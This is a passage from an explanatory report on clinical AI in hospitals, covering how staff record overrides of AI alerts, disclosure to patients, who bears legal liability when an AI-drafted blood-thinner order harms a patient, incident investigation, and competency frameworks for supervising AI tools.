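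The software's designers can meet some of these needs. An alert that shows the blood pressure reading behind its score lets a nurse find a slipped cuff in seconds. But the hospital has to put a doctor on duty for the nurse to get a reply at 2:30 in the morning.

### What to record

A record of a disagreement should include the software's output, who reviewed it, what they changed and why. The computer can automatically save the output, along with the time, the software version and the input data. It should do this when the alert appears, because the score may be different an hour later. Staff then only have to add what wasn't saved automatically, such as their reasons for the change.

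For the man with heart failure, the nurse might write: "BP of 82/50 was a slipped cuff, repeat 112/66. Pulse and temperature rising, so took bloods. Held fluid because of heart failure and normal BP. Called Dr Shah 2:17." The doctor adds his findings and his reasons for the smaller dose. A court may later read the record, but the staff who take over at seven need it first, to see that the team hasn't ruled out sepsis and that someone needs to reconsider the fluid.

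The entry "Alert reviewed, clinical judgment applied" would take less time to write but would help nobody. It would be equally true of any patient on the ward, which is a simple sign of box-ticking. Pan and colleagues want free-text fields that prompt for specific clinical details and discourage stock phrases, but staff can still paste a specific-looking sentence from yesterday's record.

A high volume of alerts makes this more likely. In Scientific American, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser hospital, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives, though policy required bedside staff to assess every one. If a nurse gets 20 alerts in a shift and takes two minutes to explain each decision, she spends 40 minutes typing. It would be better to require a written reason only when the stakes are high or she departs from the protocol,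 and to accept a single click for the rest.

A form that asks for a reason only when someone disagrees with the software makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. A nurse at the end of a long shift may give a fluid the software recommends because refusing it means filling in another box. For high-risk decisions, staff should therefore have to give a short reason whether they accept or reject the software's output.

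Pan and colleagues also want institutions to monitor how often staff override the software or bypass its safeguards, and how burdensome the checks are. The override rate is hard to interpret alone. A rate of 2% could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the alerts, and a rate of 60% could mean that the software is poor or that staff are stubborn. A clinical lead can find out which by reviewing both accepted and rejected alerts. If managers use the same figures to score individual nurses, the nurses will have a motive to click "accept" and quietly do something else, and the record will become useless for finding faults.

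Records can show that a tool isn't worth keeping. UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor called BioButton on a bone marrow transplant unit for about a year, alongside its usual monitors. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, found the alerts vague and often followed them up and found no problem. She said that when patients were really sick, nurses noticed much sooner than the device alerted them. The hospital decided against adopting it because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. To make that comparison, a hospital needs to know whether staff or the software detected each problem first, and the software's log won't include a nurse's earlier suspicion unless she wrote it down.

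### What to tell the patient

How much a patient needs to hear depends on what the software did. Pan and colleagues suggest that for a summary or a drafted note, a clinician can simply mention having used AI and checked the result. If AI helped with a diagnosis, a medication change or a treatment plan, they suggest explaining that AI supported the analysis, that the clinician reviewed it, that some uncertainty remains, and that the patient may ask questions or, where possible, decline.

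The nurse could tell the man with heart failure, "A computer program warned us that you might have an infection. I've checked you myself, and I'm worried about your temperature. The program's usual plan includes a lot of fluid, which might be bad for your heart, so a doctor is coming to decide." This takes about 15 seconds and gives him a chance to say that he has been coughing since yesterday, which might not be in his record. He can't easily decline a program that runs in the background for every patient, so offering him that choice would be misleading. A clinician should say "I reviewed it" only after doing so.

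Disclosure laws mostly cover narrower situations. California requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information to include a disclaimer and clear instructions for contacting a human, according to the summary of existing law in LegiList's *AB 2575*. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis both to tell their patients and to review the records it creates.

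California's exemption treats a reviewed message as equal to one the doctor wrote. That gives review too much credit, given how many wrong drafts the physicians in Biro's experiment failed to catch. A clinic could label reviewed messages too, perhaps with "Drafted with AI and checked by Dr Lee", so that a patient who notices the wrong medicine knows it could be a mistake and whom to call.

The instructions for contacting a human may matter more to patients than the disclaimer. In Susan's story, an older man throws a shoe at the screen where an AI nurse is explaining his discharge. The software can't understand his accent, and he doesn't know how to follow up with his specialists. He already knows he is talking to a machine, and he wants to talk to a person.

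## Who answers when delegated care causes harm

Suppose a 78-year-old woman is in hospital with a blood clot in her leg. She weighs 60 kilograms, so the hospital's software drafts an order for the usual dose of enoxaparin, a blood thinner: 60 milligrams every 12 hours. But her kidneys have got much worse since she was admitted, so she should get that dose only once a day. The new kidney result is in her record, but the software used one from two days earlier.

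The physician has 40 drafts to approve before her Saturday ward round, and she approves this one in six seconds. The nurse scans the syringe, the computer confirms that it matches the order, and he gives the injection. A pharmacist used to check such doses at weekends, but the hospital ended those checks when it bought the software. The developer updated the software 10 days ago, and nobody at the hospital has retested it. On Monday the woman bleeds into her bowel and needs intensive care.

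### Three kinds of legal and professional consequence

In professional discipline, a regulator decides whether a clinician may keep practising, and on what conditions. The process doesn't compensate the patient. To win damages for negligence, she generally has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her injury. A product liability claim depends on a defect in a product, and under strict liability she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

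| Party | Professional discipline | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Possible, for approving the order without checking it | Possible, if a competent physician would have looked at the kidney result | Normally none |
| Nurse | Possible, but weak on these facts | Possible, if a competent nurse would have questioned the dose | Normally none |
| Hospital | None as an organisation, though inspectors may act | Likely to pay for its employees' mistakes, and possibly for its own | Normally none, unless it built or substantially changed the software |
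| Developer | None | Possible, for careless design, testing or warnings | Possible, if the program was defective |

The physician is the easiest to blame. Checking kidney function is standard before giving this drug, and she could have seen the result with one click. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, describe the legal test as what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done with the information, limitations and resources available at the time. The physician could point to the 40 drafts and to a screen that displayed the old result without its date. That might persuade a court, but it seems more likely to bring the hospital into the case than to clear her.

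The nurse has a better defence. The dose was ordinary, the order carried a physician's name, and he had no indication that software had written it. His defence would be weaker if the ward's rules required nurses to check kidney function before giving enoxaparin.

The hospital usually pays for its employees' negligence, but here it also made its own mistakes. It removed the pharmacist, let an untested update run and gave one physician 40 drafts to check in a hurry. Santangelo and colleagues argue that a nominal power to override isn't enough if staffing, time pressure or screen design makes critical review unrealistic.

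They outline three common situations. Professional negligence may be the main issue when a clinician follows an obviously implausible output, product responsibility when a system departs from its documented specifications, and institutional responsibility when the organisation failed to validate, staff or monitor it. The enoxaparin order didn't look implausible, so if the manual specified that the program would use the latest kidney result, responsibility seems to lie more with the developer and the hospital than with the physician.

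However, regulators can discipline only the two clinicians, because discipline applies to people who hold a licence. In November, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, adopted a policy that AI can't be licensed as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*).

Complaints to a regulator often fail, at least in Dutch radiology, so a clinician may have more to fear from the process than from the penalty. *Medical disciplinary jurisprudence in alleged malpractice in radiology* covers 10 years of verdicts, mostly from before AI was common. Tribunals upheld 10 of 48 complaints at least in part, and issued eight warnings and two reprimands. Two of the three radiologists who appealed had the penalty reversed.

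### The AMA's framework

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy it. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when they don't control much of its development and deployment (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

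Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can require a customer to cover the vendor's losses from a lawsuit. Suppose a jury awards the woman $1 million and puts 30% of the fault on the physician, 10% on the nurse, 35% on the hospital and 25% on the developer. If the hospital employs both clinicians, it pays $750,000 and the developer pays $250,000. If the hospital has also signed a broad indemnification clause, it pays the full $1 million, and the developer has little financial reason to fix the problem. A small practice that signs the same contract may be putting its doctors' own money at risk.

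Two weeks later the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If an organisation requires staff to use a particular product, the AMA wants the organisation or the vendor to answer for harmful errors.

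The claim about control is right about part of the overdose. The physician couldn't choose which kidney result the program read, and she probably didn't know about the update. Putting much of the cost on the developer is also practical, because the developer can correct the fault once for every hospital that uses the program, whereas physicians would have to catch it again in each patient.

But she did control whether to open the laboratory results, though how much depended on the time available. Spending 60 seconds on each draft would have taken 40 minutes. Her haste was partly her choice if she could have started the round 40 minutes later, but much less so if the delay would have left patients without urgent care or if the hospital penalised late rounds.

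The phrase "as intended" is also a problem because a developer can write in its manual that a clinician must verify every dose against the full record. A physician who approves a draft in six seconds then hasn't used the product as intended, and the AMA's shield wouldn't protect her. To be of much use, a law would have to take into account whether the intended checking was feasible at the volume for which the hospital bought the software.

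### What the licensing boards expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, took a stricter position in 2024. Its guidance, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, holds the physician responsible for using AI and accountable for resulting harm. Doctors should be able to give a reason for following the software's recommendation, and should record why if they depart from it. By this standard, the six-second approval was a failure even before the woman bled, because the physician had no reason of her own for the dose. Many of the other 39 approvals were presumably failures for the same reason.

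The federation and the AMA disagree less than they seem to, because the boards decide accountability and the AMA is mostly concerned with liability. The physician could have to explain her approval to a board while the developer and the hospital pay the damages, which would make sense here. A complete legal shield might weaken her motive to check, although she would still care about her patients and could still face discipline.

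Each body also has an interest in its position. Boards exist to protect patients but have power only over licensed people, so their solutions tend to focus on what those people do. The AMA represents doctors, who face the lawsuits and pay for malpractice insurance. In June it adopted policies under which AI must remain an assistive tool under physician oversight (AMA), and in August it published a framework that keeps doctors central to care (Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026)). It wants doctors to keep authority while others take on more of the liability. Those demands are compatible when an error is hidden in the software, but harder to reconcile when the doctor's job is to catch the error.

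Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how the systems perform, because hospitals can't easily see inside them. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants regulators to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each of these groups has a reasonable argument and would save money if its position were adopted.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

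In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish warned that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish compared this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Operators can be blamed in this way when control has spread across designers, managers and machines, but people still look for a single person who was in charge.

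One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public attention centred on the pilots, who had responded with serious mistakes. But years of automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and the cockpit gave this crew confusing signals.

Tom Lawton, an intensive care doctor, and colleagues applied a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). In the usual arrangement, software makes a recommendation and a clinician decides whether to accept it. They argue that this can reduce the clinician to a sense check on the machine. The clinician stays legally answerable for the decision but doesn't understand how the software reached its recommendation or have much practical control over that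 process. Being blamed can also add to the distress clinicians often feel after harming a patient. Lawton and colleagues prefer designs in which AI supports the discussion between clinician and patient.

Both works are arguments from cases and legal reasoning, and neither measured how often blame falls on the wrong person. The enoxaparin case fits them well. The record contains the physician's name and the time of her click, but probably nothing about the manager who ended the pharmacist's checks. Reviewers often miss errors in AI-written drafts, so a hospital that relies on quick approval alone should expect some wrong doses to get through.

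The term "liability sink" describes who is held at fault better than it describes who pays. An employed clinician rarely pays the damages personally. In England, state-backed schemes cover clinical negligence claims against NHS hospitals and family doctors. But insurance can't spare the clinician the investigation, the possible disciplinary case or having to live with the harm to the patient.

The argument can also excuse too much. Sometimes the nearest human had enough time, the right information and an obvious warning, and ignored it. If another competent clinician with the same screen and the same queue would probably have caught the error, blaming the person who missed it isn't scapegoating.

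### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how ordinary people assign fault. In the best-known one, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public judged invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI.

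| What participants learned about the missed brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found it | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version of the case. About 25 more participants in every 100 sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed than when it had missed it too. Agreement with the AI gave the radiologist little protection by itself, since 50% sided with the patient in that version and 56% did when no AI was used. Agreement helped much more when participants also knew that the AI was fallible. Bernstein suspects that many people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. Hospitals therefore have a legal as well as a clinical reason to measure their software's error rates locally.

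In a follow-up study in March 2026, the same group gave 282 people a case in which an AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist rejected the warning. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). An independent first reading may therefore help a radiologist in court even where its clinical benefit is uncertain, but it requires reading every scan twice.

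In both studies, every warning the AI gave was correct, so participants never judged a radiologist who followed a false alarm. A doctor who read only these results would conclude that it is safest to act on every warning, which worries Grayson Baird, one of the researchers. If doctors did this, patients would face anxiety and unnecessary tests, and everyone would pay more for health care.

Another set of experiments does include doctors who follow the AI and harm the patient. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a case about cancer treatment (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the US and Germany (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.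 In each version of the case, the hospital's AI recommends a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
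| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups were hardest on a doctor who rejected standard advice, and so departed from both the AI and normal practice. When the advice was non-standard, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made no meaningful difference to the ratings.

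Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI. On a seven-point scale, US adults gave a doctor who chose the standard dose an average score of 5.45 if the AI agreed and 5.03 if it didn't. For a doctor who chose the non-standard dose, the averages were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's agreement raised the score by about 0.4 points in both cases. This is a modest effect, and even the lowest average was on the favourable side of the midpoint.

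These results count against the strongest form of the liability-sink argument, because people didn't especially condemn doctors who followed AI advice that ended in harm. But they help the physician in the enoxaparin case only a little, because nobody would defend giving a woman with failing kidneys twice the daily amount of a blood thinner, whereas an unusual chemotherapy dose can be a reasonable judgment about an individual patient.

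All participants read a short scenario alone, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and argue with each other. Tacconelli and colleagues collected the answers in 2023 and 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since. They also told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing to prove.

### Cases and settlements so far

Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI. In 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled on a wrongful-death claim involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the tool's developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors. This is close to what Elish and Lawton feared, since a single sentence in a contract made the doctors responsible regardless of what they could check in practice. Other states needn't follow Alabama, and a ruling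 about one screening tool may not extend to software that drafts orders or acts alone.

An older review of radiology in the UK and Ireland, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, also found courts reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, sees a change in the US. He told Bettelheim that courts across the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He was speaking about AI in general, so malpractice cases may take longer to reflect this.

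A state can use consumer protection law against a developer of clinical AI before anyone proves that an error hurt a patient. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals, in a case that involved no injured patient. The state alleged that the company had made misleading claims about how rarely its product invented information. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about the product's accuracy and risks.

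More lawsuits over AI will probably come. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes Leonard Berlin's study of malpractice claims in Cook County, Illinois, where the first claim over ultrasound came more than 10 years after the technology arrived. The first claim took eight years for CT and four for MRI. Many claims also settle confidentially, so the small number of court judgments isn't evidence that AI has caused little harm.

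### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect or the causal link, provided the injured person shows that it is likely.

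Two other provisions would matter in the enoxaparin case. A developer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, so a clause like the one in Alabama wouldn't defeat her claim. The developer's liability to her also wouldn't be reduced if someone else, such as the physician, contributed to the harm, though the developer could try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

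Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification can bring a product under the new ones. In the first years, patients and developers are likely to argue about when the hospital's version reached the market. Santangelo and colleagues note that the directive leaves causation and professional fault, including physician negligence, to national law. The European Commission has abandoned a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI.

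The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. For AI in medical devices, lawmakers have postponed these duties to August 2028. Rules on medical devices and data protection already apply.

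A separate duty to ensure that staff have sufficient AI literacy took effect in February 2025. Later that year, the Commission proposed replacing it with a requirement that governments encourage such training, so employers should check the current wording. Hospitals would be unwise to delay training, because a court can already treat poor training as negligence.

In the United States, no single federal law determines who pays. Malpractice is mostly a matter of state law, and states also differ on whether software counts as a product. A manufacturer often meets its duty to warn by informing the doctor rather than the patient, which makes the doctor's decision more important. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software only if it meets the definition of a medical device, and is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework.

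Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires healthcare organisations that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from the decision-support tools they use, according to the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*. State laws such as California's AB 1979 and Texas's SB 1188 add further duties.

*The new malpractice frontier* (Medical Economics, 2025) points out that the standard of care may also come to include AI. Santangelo and colleagues expect that it could then be negligent to use a poorly validated tool too early, or to refuse a well-tested one that guidelines recommend.

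**United Kingdom.** A patient can sue under ordinary negligence law. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it was written when software usually came on a disk or inside a machine, and it is unclear whether the Act covers software a hospital uses over the internet. The Law Commission of England and Wales began reviewing the Act in 2025. Until Parliament changes it, a British patient may have to prove negligence in cases where an EU patient would only have to prove a defect.

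NHS organisations in England must also follow two digital safety standards. DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to manage its product's clinical risks, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that deploys it. A missing risk assessment doesn't prove negligence, but an organisation would find it hard to justify to a judge. Findings by Oskrochi and colleagues suggest that many trusts lack these assessments.

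### Investigating the overdose

The hospital's first duty is to treat the woman and tell her and her family what happened. It should also stop the software from drafting doses that depend on kidney function, then search for every patient whose order since the update used an old result, because others may still be on the wrong dose. If the hospital interviews the physician first, it could lose a day in which it might have prevented another bleed.

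Next, someone has to preserve the evidence before another update changes it. Investigators need the software's saved inputs and output, as well as a record of what the physician's screen displayed and how long her queue was. Writing about robotic surgery, Santangelo and colleagues warn that causes may be practically impossible to reconstruct without technical logs that different systems can share. The hospital should secure access to these logs in its contract, because a developer facing a lawsuit has little reason to volunteer them.

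Investigators already know the outcome, which makes the error look obvious. Berlin observed the same thing in trials over missed X-ray findings. Once someone points to the abnormality, jurors can see it and find it hard to forgive a trained radiologist for missing it. Highlighting a kidney result in yellow in an investigation report has the same effect.

A test can reduce this hindsight bias. The hospital could put the enoxaparin draft among 39 ordinary ones in a training system and ask 10 other physicians to review them all in the time their colleague had. If seven approve the enoxaparin draft, replacing her would do little to protect the next patient. Ten people are too few to estimate a miss rate, and they may be more careful because they know it is an exercise. But several misses would be good evidence that the error wasn't unique to one doctor.

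The investigators then examine every point at which someone or something could have stopped the dose.

| Safeguard | What happened | What to find out | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | Used an old kidney result | Did the update cause this, and does it affect other drugs? | Block the draft if a newer result exists |
| Test after the update | Nobody did it | Who received the developer's notice? | Keep new versions off until they pass a fixed set of cases |
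| Physician's approval | Took six seconds | How long do her colleagues take, and was the result's date visible? | Show the latest result and its date, and limit the queue |
| Pharmacist's check | The hospital had ended it | Who decided this, and on what evidence? | Restore it for high-risk drugs |
| Nurse's check | The scanner only matched the syringe to the order | Could he see the kidney result? | Display it before he gives the drug |

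Blocking the draft is a much stronger change than emailing physicians to ask them to take more care, because the block still works at the end of a long shift, while the email will have little effect by the following month. Several of the changes also cost money or reverse a senior manager's decision, so the findings need to go to someone with authority over staffing and contracts. *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) describes the AMA's advice that health systems establish executive accountability before introducing AI. Because managers' decisions are part of this case, at least one investigator should come from outside the hospital.

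Looking for causes in the system doesn't excuse everyone in it. If the logs show that the physician always approves drafts in six seconds, even on quiet days when colleagues take a minute, different people should examine her conduct in a separate process. In England, the NHS's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework keeps decisions about blame and liability out of reviews meant for learning. If staff expect a safety interview to become evidence against them, the nurse may not mention that he had wondered about the dose, and nobody will find out why he didn't feel able to ask.

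The hospital also has to report the injury externally, because other hospitals may be running the same version with the same fault. If the program counts as a medical device, a US hospital must report the serious injury to the manufacturer within 10 working days, and UK hospitals can use the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme. Three months later, someone should run the woman's case through the current version of the software to check that it stops the order, and then look at how many drafts the Saturday physician has to approve.

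## Teaching and assessing the skills

The physician who approved the enoxaparin order needed more time, a better screen, and the habit of checking the date of a kidney result before accepting a dose. A teacher can train that habit, and an assessor can see whether she has it. Someone can sincerely agree that AI has limitations and still approve a draft in six seconds, so an aim such as "understands the limitations of AI" is much harder to assess.

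### Skills by role

The table lists skills that an assessor could watch someone perform, in a simulation or at work.

| Role | Setting limits | Finding a fault | Stopping and escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Says which drafts she won't approve without opening the patient's record | Finds an outdated kidney result behind a drafted dose | Cancels the order, finds out whether anyone has given the drug, and tells the nurse |
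| Nurse | Tells an assistant which signs of illness the warning program can't detect | Traces a sepsis alert to a reading from a slipped blood pressure cuff | Holds the unsafe part of the protocol and calls a named doctor, with a deadline |
| Technician | States which questions the ultrasound software can help to answer | Recognises that a saved clip is too poor to interpret | Turns down a request outside those limits, and calls the physician if the patient gets worse |
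| Team leader | Writes down what an AI agent may do and who takes over when it stops | Notices that escalations have fallen sharply since an update | Suspends the agent, moves staff to the manual process and has someone check recent cases |

Trainees need to practise stopping an agent because it involves more than pressing a button. *From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks for a patient's social history in order to renew a prescription. The clinician should refuse, since a renewal doesn't require it. In a harder exercise, the trainee would have to notice that an agent is working on the wrong patient after it has sent two messages to the pharmacy. Stopping the agent would prevent a third message but wouldn't recall the first two. The assessor would check whether the trainee finds out what the agent has done, phones the pharmacy and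 tells whoever is taking over.

### What the frameworks cover

Cao and colleagues divide the skills into three tiers. Tier 1 is for all clinical staff and covers writing instructions for AI, supervising agents, checking outputs, protecting privacy and telling patients about AI. Tier 2 is for a smaller group of "superusers", who interpret error rates and reports on bias, and decide where AI output enters the workflow. Tier 3 is for leaders who write policy and manage updates. In one example, an informatics director sees that an agent's accuracy in writing discharge summaries has dropped below 95% after the hospital changed its note template. The director restores the previous version, or switches the agent off if that isn't possible.

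The scheme's main strength is that it gives an observable action for each skill, such as correcting an invented dose by checking the patient's laboratory results. But it is a proposal based on a reading of the literature, and Cao and colleagues call for studies to validate it. They also concede that only well-funded academic hospitals may be able to run the committees it requires for tier 3.

*A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education*, by Cai, Zhu and colleagues, describes six domains: patient-centred care, ethics, privacy, technical proficiency, bias and generative AI. Each has four levels, taken from Miller's pyramid, a standard model in medical education. A learner first knows something, then knows how to apply it, shows how in a simulation, and finally does it in practice. Cai and colleagues refined the framework with answers from 24 experts in Singapore and used it to design a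 course of five modules.

Nine educators then rated 25 elements of the course in a Delphi process, in which panel members answer separately, see a summary of the group's comments and answer again. They agreed on 16 elements in the first round and the other nine in the second. The second round had an easier rule for agreement, which weakens the claim of "complete consensus". Six of the nine elements left after the first round already had the support of eight educators, enough to pass under the later rule, and had failed only because too few educators gave them the top score. These six included the assessment plans for all five modules, so the panel had reservations about how each module would test its learners.

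The assessments also don't match the framework's highest level, "Do," which means using a skill in real clinical practice. The course assesses this level through group projects, such as adapting a basic AI model to a health care problem. That is a reasonable exercise for a future developer, but it provides little evidence of whether a nurse would question a bad alert during a night shift.

Health Education England, now part of NHS England, sorts staff by their role in relation to AI. Shapers set policy, drivers lead adoption in an organisation, creators build the systems, embedders install and monitor them, and users work with them. This is a practical way to decide who needs which course. But the "user" category includes both the technician who scans a patient with AI guidance and the physician who relies on that scan, and they need different skills.

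*Clinical Competency in the Age of AI*, a white paper, reviewed 445 studies and 23 frameworks, including Health Education England's. According to Patient Safety Learning, it identified four skills as most critical for patient safety: appraising AI recommendations, detecting biased output, escalating concerns, and protecting professional moral accountability. It found that existing frameworks mostly reduced these skills to statements of awareness for frontline staff. The white paper proposes its own framework of five domains across three career stages, so its writers had some interest in finding gaps in the others, but its criticism fits much of what the other reviews and frameworks contain.

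General knowledge of AI gets more attention than teamwork. In *AI in the Health Sector*, Gazquez-Garcia, Sánchez-Bocanegra and Sevillano (2025) found only seven studies that focused on the skills clinicians need. Six covered the fundamentals of AI, five covered ethics and law, and three covered communication and teamwork. Of those three, one stressed working with AI experts, another talking to patients, and the third supervising AI as a team. They searched in late 2023, before AI agents were common in health care.

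The newer frameworks cover the supervision of software better. Roughly half of the 12 sample actions in Cao's scheme involve checking AI, limiting it or deciding who steps in. Two of the 24 cells in Cai's grid explicitly mention clinician oversight. But neither framework describes how to delegate to a colleague who uses AI. A team that wants to teach that skill will have to write its own objectives, and the five rights of delegation are probably a better starting point than either framework.

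### DEFT-AI at the bedside

Much clinical teaching takes place in short conversations about a patient, to which trainees now often bring an AI's opinion. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, New England Journal of Medicine, 2025) presents a structure for these conversations called DEFT-AI, which stands for "diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement" (Medical Brief, *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*).

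Suppose a trainee has seen a 79-year-old woman who became confused overnight. The trainee tells her supervisor that the cause is a urinary infection and that the AI agrees.

The supervisor begins with diagnosis, asking about both the trainee's reasoning and her use of the AI. "What did you think before you asked it?" he says. She had suspected an infection because the urine test was positive. He asks what she typed, and she shows him: "79-year-old woman, confused, positive urine dipstick, likely UTI?" She had left out the diuretic that the patient had started three weeks earlier.

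He then asks what evidence counts against an infection. The patient has no fever, no pain on passing urine and a normal white cell count. He also asks whether she checked the AI's answer against anything else, and she admits that she didn't.

He lets her judge herself before he gives feedback. "I gave it my answer and it gave it back to me," she says. He agrees and adds that she had examined the patient well and already had the facts she needed to doubt the diagnosis.

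He then explains that women of this age often have bacteria in their urine without it making them ill, and that a new diuretic can lower sodium enough to cause confusion. They open the blood results and find a sodium level of 121, when it should be at least 135. He also explains that the AI is more likely to agree when a question contains the expected answer.

Finally, he recommends that for her next 10 patients, she write down three possible diagnoses before opening the AI, give it each patient's full list of medicines, and ask it what she has missed.

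The conversation takes about five minutes. Its most useful question is probably the one about what she typed, because without it the supervisor would have counted two opinions in favour of infection when there was only one. DEFT-AI also distinguishes two ways of working with AI. A "centaur" divides the task with AI and keeps the critical decisions, which the framework recommends for risky or uncertain work. A "cyborg" works with AI throughout, which it recommends for routine tasks.

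In *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, Hill points out that supervisors can use DEFT-AI on their next ward round without help from the IT department. Hill also warns that if supervisors never show how they use AI, residents will use it "badly — and privately." DEFT-AI depends on trainees admitting that they used AI, and they will soon stop telling a supervisor who treats every admission as cheating.

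DEFT-AI is a teaching proposal supported by established ideas about supervision rather than by a trial. It was written for diagnosis, but a supervisor could adapt it to delegation by asking what the trainee let the software do, what she checked herself, and who knows about the work she didn't check.

### Entrustment and competence without AI

Entrustment is a supervisor's decision about how much supervision a person needs for a given task, which medical educators call an entrustable professional activity. They often use five levels of entrustment. The trainee may only watch, do the task with a supervisor in the room, do it with a supervisor available nearby, do it alone, or supervise others. A trainee can be at different levels for different tasks.

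Reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients could be one such activity. At the second level, the trainee would approve replies and a supervisor would read each one before it was sent. At the third, the trainee would send replies herself and the supervisor would read them later that day. The supervisor would decide whether to move her up based on many observed cases and on whether she asks for help when a case is beyond her ability. Asking for help matters as much as accuracy, because no test will cover everything she might meet.

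*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* extends the idea to AI tools used in education, such as those that screen medical school applications. It proposes judging each tool's ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is a suitable criterion for software because an institution can test it. Integrity and benevolence make more sense as criteria for judging the company that supplies the tool.

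A related proposal would have trainees show they can do a task without AI before they use AI for it. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, applies to dentistry a framework that Ke and colleagues published in Nature Medicine. As Developments Today describes the framework, learners first show that they can reason through problems unaided, then learn how far to trust AI output, and only then use AI in supervised clinical work. For the first phase, Quinn suggests written and oral exams without AI, and X-ray interpretation with the AI disabled.

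The main argument for this order is that people can't judge an answer in a subject they don't know. A dental student who has never learned to find decay on an X-ray can't tell when the software has missed some. Good results with AI don't show that she has learned to find it herself. Quinn cites a review of AI-assisted decay detection in dental education, which found some improvement in detection but little evidence of lasting learning. The concern is "never-skilling", in which trainees never acquire an ability because software has always done the task for them.

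However, Quinn describes the argument as theoretical. It draws on research into how people learn and on early findings from outside clinical work. Nobody knows how much unaided practice is enough, or when to introduce AI. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) also want students to learn to write notes before editing AI-written ones, but they leave the timing to future studies.

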